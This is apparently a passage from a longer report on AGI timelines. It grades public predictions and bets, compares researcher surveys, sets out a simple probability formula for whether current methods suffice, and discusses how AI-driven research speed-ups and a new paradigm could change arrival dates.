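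Several tasks are also beyond almost every human. A reader commenting below the terms objected, as Forrester later did, that such tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Marcus and Brundage had already described four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. AI must complete at least two of those four for Brundage to win.

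Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not agree that failure would be evidence against it. The tasks are so hard that a system that could do everything an ordinary office worker does might still fail too many of them. When Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply to Huang, he treated them as requirements for AGI, which the original terms don't support.

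### What scaling advocates promised

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

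Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Some teams may well have passed 90% by then, but his prediction was about code in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. If AI's share of the code across Anthropic was still below 90% in May 2026, even his own company had taken more than twice as long as he predicted. But that share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been much further off.

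The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, because people may still decide what to build and check the result. Amodei himself called it a very weak criterion in the Patel interview.

Predictions about AGI itself have done worse. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus proposed a bet against this, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* relayed an offer by the investor Damion Hankejh to raise it to $10 million. *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* explained that Marcus would win if there was a single intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Musk's representatives did not answer the *Wall Street Journal*'s questions about the bet. In January 2026, after the date had passed, Musk changed his prediction to the end of 2026 or 2027.

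Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as another miss. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is still open. The Riemann proof makes it less far-fetched in mathematics than it sounded at the time, but agents' poor results on open-ended research make it unlikely that systems will reach that level in most disciplines within a few months.

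Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is easier to grade because it makes many dated predictions. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and then rapidly speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

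The scenario put the superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. This simple calculation assumes that 2025's pace continued, and Kokotajlo had considered 2027 a likely year rather than his middle estimate. Still, on this measure the scenario was about a year late, a much smaller error than the "never" of sceptics who dismissed it as science fiction.

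Professional forecasters and outside experts have more often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance, and forecasters with outstanding records a 2.3% chance, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

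Scaling advocates have tended to predict AGI and economic change too early, while experts and sceptics have tended to predict high test scores too late. A forecaster could correct for both errors by expecting high test scores soon and allowing more time for AI to affect ordinary work.

### Which predictions to count

Marcus's 16 out of 17 is a success rate of 94%. AI Forecast Ledger rates only one of the five settled forecasts on its list as correct, or 20%, and most of the misses came from people who expected fast progress. The two rates can't be compared directly, because Marcus chose and graded his own predictions, while the ledger collects what it calls the loudest public predictions, which are likely to be extreme. The list includes Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a profession that grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

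Counting correct predictions also ignores how surprising each one was. A better measure compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. In October 2025, Metaculus put the chance of AGI by the end of that year at 4%, which left 96% for Marcus's prediction that it would not arrive. Even if Marcus had been certain, the result would favour his judgement over the platform's by a factor of only 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04. His prediction that GPT-5 would not be released in 2024 was stronger evidence of good judgement. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of a release that year at 76%, which left 24% for no release. If Marcus had given no release an 80% chance, the result would favour his judgement over the market's by a factor of 0.8 / 0.24, or about 3.3.

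The ledger's single hit also needs this correction. It is listed as a correct prediction of the Olympiad gold medal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, but Yudkowsky had given the medal a probability of at least 16% and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky thought it would probably not happen, though the outcome still favours his forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least two.

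Correctly predicting that AGI will not arrive in a given year also gives little evidence about when it will. Suppose a sceptic makes this prediction every January and AGI arrives in the thirtieth year. She will have been right 29 times out of 30, but her record after five years would have looked the same whether AGI was one year away or fifty. Marcus's correct predictions of no AGI in 2024 and 2025 therefore count against Musk's dates but barely against a forecast of 2030.

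One remedy is to grade every prediction a person makes, so that no one can pick only the best or worst examples. For instance, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter between 2022 and 2026. But this method can credit a writer many times for repeating the same safe claim, and it gives a prediction that hallucinations will persist as much weight as one about AGI.

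Another approach is to fix the list of predictions in advance and publish every verdict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, does this with its own forecasts and never edits the original wording. Of its ten forecasts from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Its editors do the grading themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial scores.

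A bet that depends on a published number can avoid most of these disputes, because no panel has to decide what counts as Oscar-calibre. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for MacAskill's side if they think their chance of winning is above 20%. However, the bet measures growth rather than intelligence, and a machine could meet most definitions of AGI years before the economy grew that fast.

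## Surveys and forecasting models: how a new paradigm changes the date

LeCun, Marcus and Amodei each have a company, a reputation or an old argument to defend when they talk about dates. Surveys cover hundreds of researchers with less at stake. But few surveys cover both whether AGI needs a new paradigm and when it will arrive, so forecasters have to connect answers from separate surveys.

### What researchers think of present methods

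Sceptics most often cite a result from the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, who had just said that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

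AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other machines with bodies. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

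The wording is a bigger problem, because respondents may have interpreted "current approaches" differently. The panel that ran the survey worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when the first reasoning models had only just come out. Some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean larger pretraining runs, in which case their answers support reading (a), while others may have included reinforcement learning and tools, which would support reading (b). The question also gave no date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2032.

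The 76% is the share of respondents who thought present methods were unlikely to succeed, so it also doesn't imply that those methods have a 24% chance of success. If everyone in the 76% gave them a 30% chance and everyone else gave them 80%, the average would be 42%.

In the survey, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions favored symbolic methods. That slightly supports Marcus's position, but nobody can measure how much of human-level reasoning has to be symbolic. The panel listed gaps in the systems of the time, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Planning has improved greatly since then, at least in software and games.

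A poll from October 2026 asked about both the method and the date. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports these answers:

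| Does AGI need a breakthrough? | Share | When will AGI arrive? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, a fundamental one | 52.4% | It exists already | 22.3% |
| Present methods might be enough | 26.2% | Within two years | 24.3% |
| Present methods are enough | 19.4% | In three to five years | 19.4% |

The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so we can't conclude that support for a new paradigm fell from 76% to 52%. One survey had 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this one wasn't random.

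Of the 103 respondents, 54 said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 68 said it exists or will arrive within five years. Those answers total 122, so at least 19 people must have given both. It would be contradictory to say that AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough, so these respondents most likely expect the breakthrough soon. For superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best human experts in many fields, the share who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

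### Surveys that ask for a date

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents in 2016 thought this had an even chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in the latest, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The largest shift, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were carried out before and after ChatGPT's release.

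AI Impacts also asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds date for this was 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to the extra time that economic deployment takes. But AI Impacts asks only when people could build such machines, not when employers would use them. Its researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording explain part of it.

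The answers also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability reaches a given level, and others for the probability by a given year. In earlier rounds, the second form produced later dates. Answers that depend this much on wording can show which way opinion is moving, but they are weak evidence for the specific year 2042.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The researchers think staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there. The respondents answered before most of the progress described in earlier sections, including Astra's games and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

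The Forecasting Research Institute has a more recent panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI has two conditions:

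- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it.
- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' 50% date was 2047.

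Journalists often shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which omits the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% nearer 2057. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The dates are so late partly because of the definition. A single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI, and people may take years to agree that it has arrived. The experts also seem to expect slow progress on narrower measures. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

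Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version mostly requires a single system to pass tests of conversation, reading and mathematics and to learn an old video game. The stronger version also requires the system to be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and many may already expect rapid progress. But each question drew around 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, who can update their forecasts and have an incentive to do so, unlike the people who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024.

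### Dates from people who expect present methods to work

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and, as a hunch, about even odds that it would take only one to three. He uses the phrase to mean millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer.

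Other scaling advocates give dates for the automation of AI research instead of for AGI. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target rather than a forecast.

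*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written with Halstead, Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gives even odds of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland expects it later but moved his date by a similar amount.

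Following individuals this way has an advantage over comparing surveys, because an average can change when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts recruits a new sample each time, which may explain some of its shift from 2047 to 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem for one question by comparing the answers of the same 264 people nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, experts moved up 0.2 points and superforecasters 0.39, so at least some of them had changed their minds.

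| Who | Date | What would arrive | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | Systems better than almost all people at almost everything | January 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Even odds within one to three years, 90% within ten | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | February 2026 |
| Jack Clark | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that builds its successor without people | May 2026 |
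| OpenAI | March 2028 (target) | Automated AI researcher | September 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Even odds by mid-2028 | Automated coder | April 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | After April 2031, even in the best case | Human-level intelligence, including physical competence | April 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2030 to 2045 | System that learns as well as a person | November 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | About 2035 | AGI | October 2025 |
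| Gary Marcus | 2036 at the earliest | AGI | 2026 |

The two camps are closer than they look in the table. An AI that can write all of a company's software could arrive in 2028, and a machine with the physical sense of a ten-year-old in 2040, without contradicting any forecast in the table, except perhaps Amodei's. In one respect, though, the camps are further apart than they look. LeCun and Marcus give the earliest date they consider possible, while Kokotajlo gives an even-odds date, so LeCun's and Marcus's even-odds dates must be later than the ones listed.

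### How the claim enters a forecast

Let p be the probability that present methods are enough, so that reading (b) is false. Let F(T) be the chance that AGI arrives by year T if they are enough, and G(T) the chance that it arrives by then if they aren't. The overall forecast is

P(AGI by T) = p · F(T) + (1 − p) · G(T)

The examples below apply the formula to invented values of F and G, first for an optimist about present methods and then for a sceptic.

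| Year | F | G | Forecast with p = 0.8 | Forecast with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50% | 20% |
| 2035 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 70% | 40% |
| 2040 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82% | 58% |
| 2050 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 91% | 79% |

The optimist gives even odds of general intelligence by 2030, and the sceptic gives even odds by about 2038. Moving from the optimist's view to the sceptic's, which is about as far as a person can move without becoming certain, would delay the date by about eight years but would not imply that general intelligence will never arrive.

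Moving p by some amount changes the forecast for any year by that amount times F − G. For 2030, the disagreement about p changes the forecast by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percentage points. If the forecaster thought a breakthrough could come quickly and raised G for 2030 from 0.1 to 0.3, the same disagreement would change the forecast by only 18 points. Much of the argument between LeCun and Amodei concerns p, but G deserves at least as much attention from anyone who wants a date.

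The formula also helps explain why published forecasts differ so much. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the central estimates from compute-centric models, like those from prediction markets, fall in the 2030s. Compute-centric models use trends in processing power, investment and training computation to calculate when companies will be able to afford the computation they estimate AGI would need. This calculation is valid only if present methods, or ordinary improvements to them, can produce AGI given enough computation. The result is therefore close to F, the forecast that assumes scaling works. Marcus's estimate of a decade or more assumes it doesn't, so it is part of G. The two estimates can differ by many years without contradicting each other, and neither is a complete forecast without a value for p.

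Choosing p is hard because it depends on the definition of AGI. A forecaster might reasonably choose 0.8 for a system that does office work and 0.3 for one that can also run an unfamiliar home. F is below 1 even for an optimist, because methods that are good enough may still take years to scale, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can slow down for safety reasons.

The passage of time should also change p. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster who started with p = 0.8 has to revise it to

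0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.64

because a late arrival is more likely if present methods aren't enough. She would still think them more likely than not to succeed. By the same reasoning, a sceptic with p = 0.2 would end up at 0.1. Another four years without AGI would therefore not settle the argument, though it would bring both of them closer to LeCun.

### Whether a missing breakthrough means a long wait

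Suppose AGI needs a new idea that would take ten years to find and develop at today's pace of research. If AI makes research three times as fast after the second year, people do two years' worth in the first two years and the other eight in 8/3 years. The whole project takes

2 + 8/3 ≈ 4.7 years

so AGI would arrive in 2031 instead of 2036. Language models would have brought their own replacement forward by more than five years. A forecaster can therefore accept everything Marcus says about missing breakthroughs and still doubt his date.

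The argument depends on the tripling, and the best evidence for large speed-ups comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

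If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Starting after year two, as before, that would shorten the ten-year project to about 7.9 years. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps people with work they lead themselves, or lower, since people have to check what it does. Tripling is believable because Claude's share of the work went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

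People have misjudged their own speed before. In a 2025 experiment, METR had experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to take a similar measurement inside an AI company before relying on the company's impression of its own speed.

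The sceptics have three replies. The first is from Ramez Naam, who judged in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's own research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's figures up to October weaken that objection, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March.

The second reply is that some parts of research don't speed up. If a large network takes six weeks to train, writing the code faster doesn't shorten the training, and computing power is limited. If such waiting takes up 40% of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers could make the project only 2.5 times as fast. The ten-year project would take at least 5.2 years. The waiting limits the speed-up but leaves most of it intact. This reply is also weaker for new paradigms than for language models, because people can test many new ideas on networks as small as LeWorldModel.

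Ideas may also get harder to find as a field matures. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research becomes harder in the same way, part of any speed-up will only offset the added difficulty.

The third reply is the strongest. Agents do best on well-defined tasks with a clear result, but finding a new paradigm requires deciding which problem matters and recognising a promising answer. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but not the research. An AI company could therefore automate most of its programming and still have people working on the missing idea at the usual pace.

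Recent events in computer science make even this reply harder to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about problems that computers can solve only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it about 25 years ago, were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo thinks AI may now do much or most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

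If the result survives the review, language models will have overturned an assumption behind hundreds of studies, which takes more than engineering. But other people had already posed that problem, and a proof is either valid or not. Nobody has stated the problem of general intelligence so precisely. Even if a model proposed a thousand new learning methods, someone would still have to train networks with them to find out which ones work.

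Even with these limits, AI is likely to speed up the search somewhat. It can run more experiments, reproduce old papers and write the software for an unfamiliar design, and LeCun's company can use this help just as Anthropic can. If research runs 1.35 to 3 times faster after two years, a breakthrough that would take ten years at today's pace would take roughly five to eight.

Larger speed-ups are possible if AI starts to take over whole research projects. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long projects by mid-2028. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of its panel to AI's effect on AI research because some experts expect this effect to cause an explosion of capabilities (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).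 In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% expected that to take between three and 25 years.

### A late start and a fast finish

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees with LeCun that language models will not lead to general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this should make people more worried, because the next paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence with very little further work.

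Byrnes points out that people invented science, farming and rockets without anyone to copy from, using brains that run on about 20 watts. He takes this as evidence that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered way of learning that needs far less computation and data than a language model does. He expects that while researchers are missing an essential piece of it, their systems will do nothing impressive and most of the industry will ignore them. Once they have all the pieces, he argues, the chips, data centres and money that companies assembled for language models will already be available.

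He guesses that the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions that he takes *AI 2027* to imply for language models. A company with 100 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. He doesn't know when the new paradigm will come, but tends to say 5 to 25 years.

The history of AI gives little support for such a short final step. GPT-1 came out in 2018, and eight years of rapidly growing investment have produced systems that most people in the field still don't call AGI. LeCun's design, the best-funded alternative, has improved more slowly since he published it in 2022. Byrnes could answer that he has neither approach in mind, which is true but makes his estimate hard to test. The brain is also less of a shortcut than it seems, because evolution took hundreds of millions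 of years to set up the way it learns.

Even a forecaster who doesn't accept the figure of 30 person-years can take from the argument that AGI could arrive late and still arrive suddenly. Anyone can follow language models' test scores from month to month, but a new paradigm might show no progress on those tests until shortly before it overtook language models. In the formula, G could stay close to zero for years and then rise steeply, so someone who is confident that AGI is ten years away because it needs a breakthrough shouldn't also count on several years of warning.

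### What counts as a long timeline now

In her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that the meaning of a "long" timeline has changed. Sceptics used to say that human-level AI was many decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Now people known for doubting the hype often say ten or twenty years. Toner thinks people can still argue that human-level AI is extremely unlikely within 20 years, but should treat this as a minority position and accept the burden of proof.

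The dates in this section support her view, since even LeCun's and Marcus's earliest dates are only about five and ten years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are among the most cautious large groups, and their definition of AGI is one of the most demanding. Yet interpolating between their answers gives about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046. Few governments would ignore that chance of such a large change, even though it is far from a prediction that AGI will arrive within 20 years.
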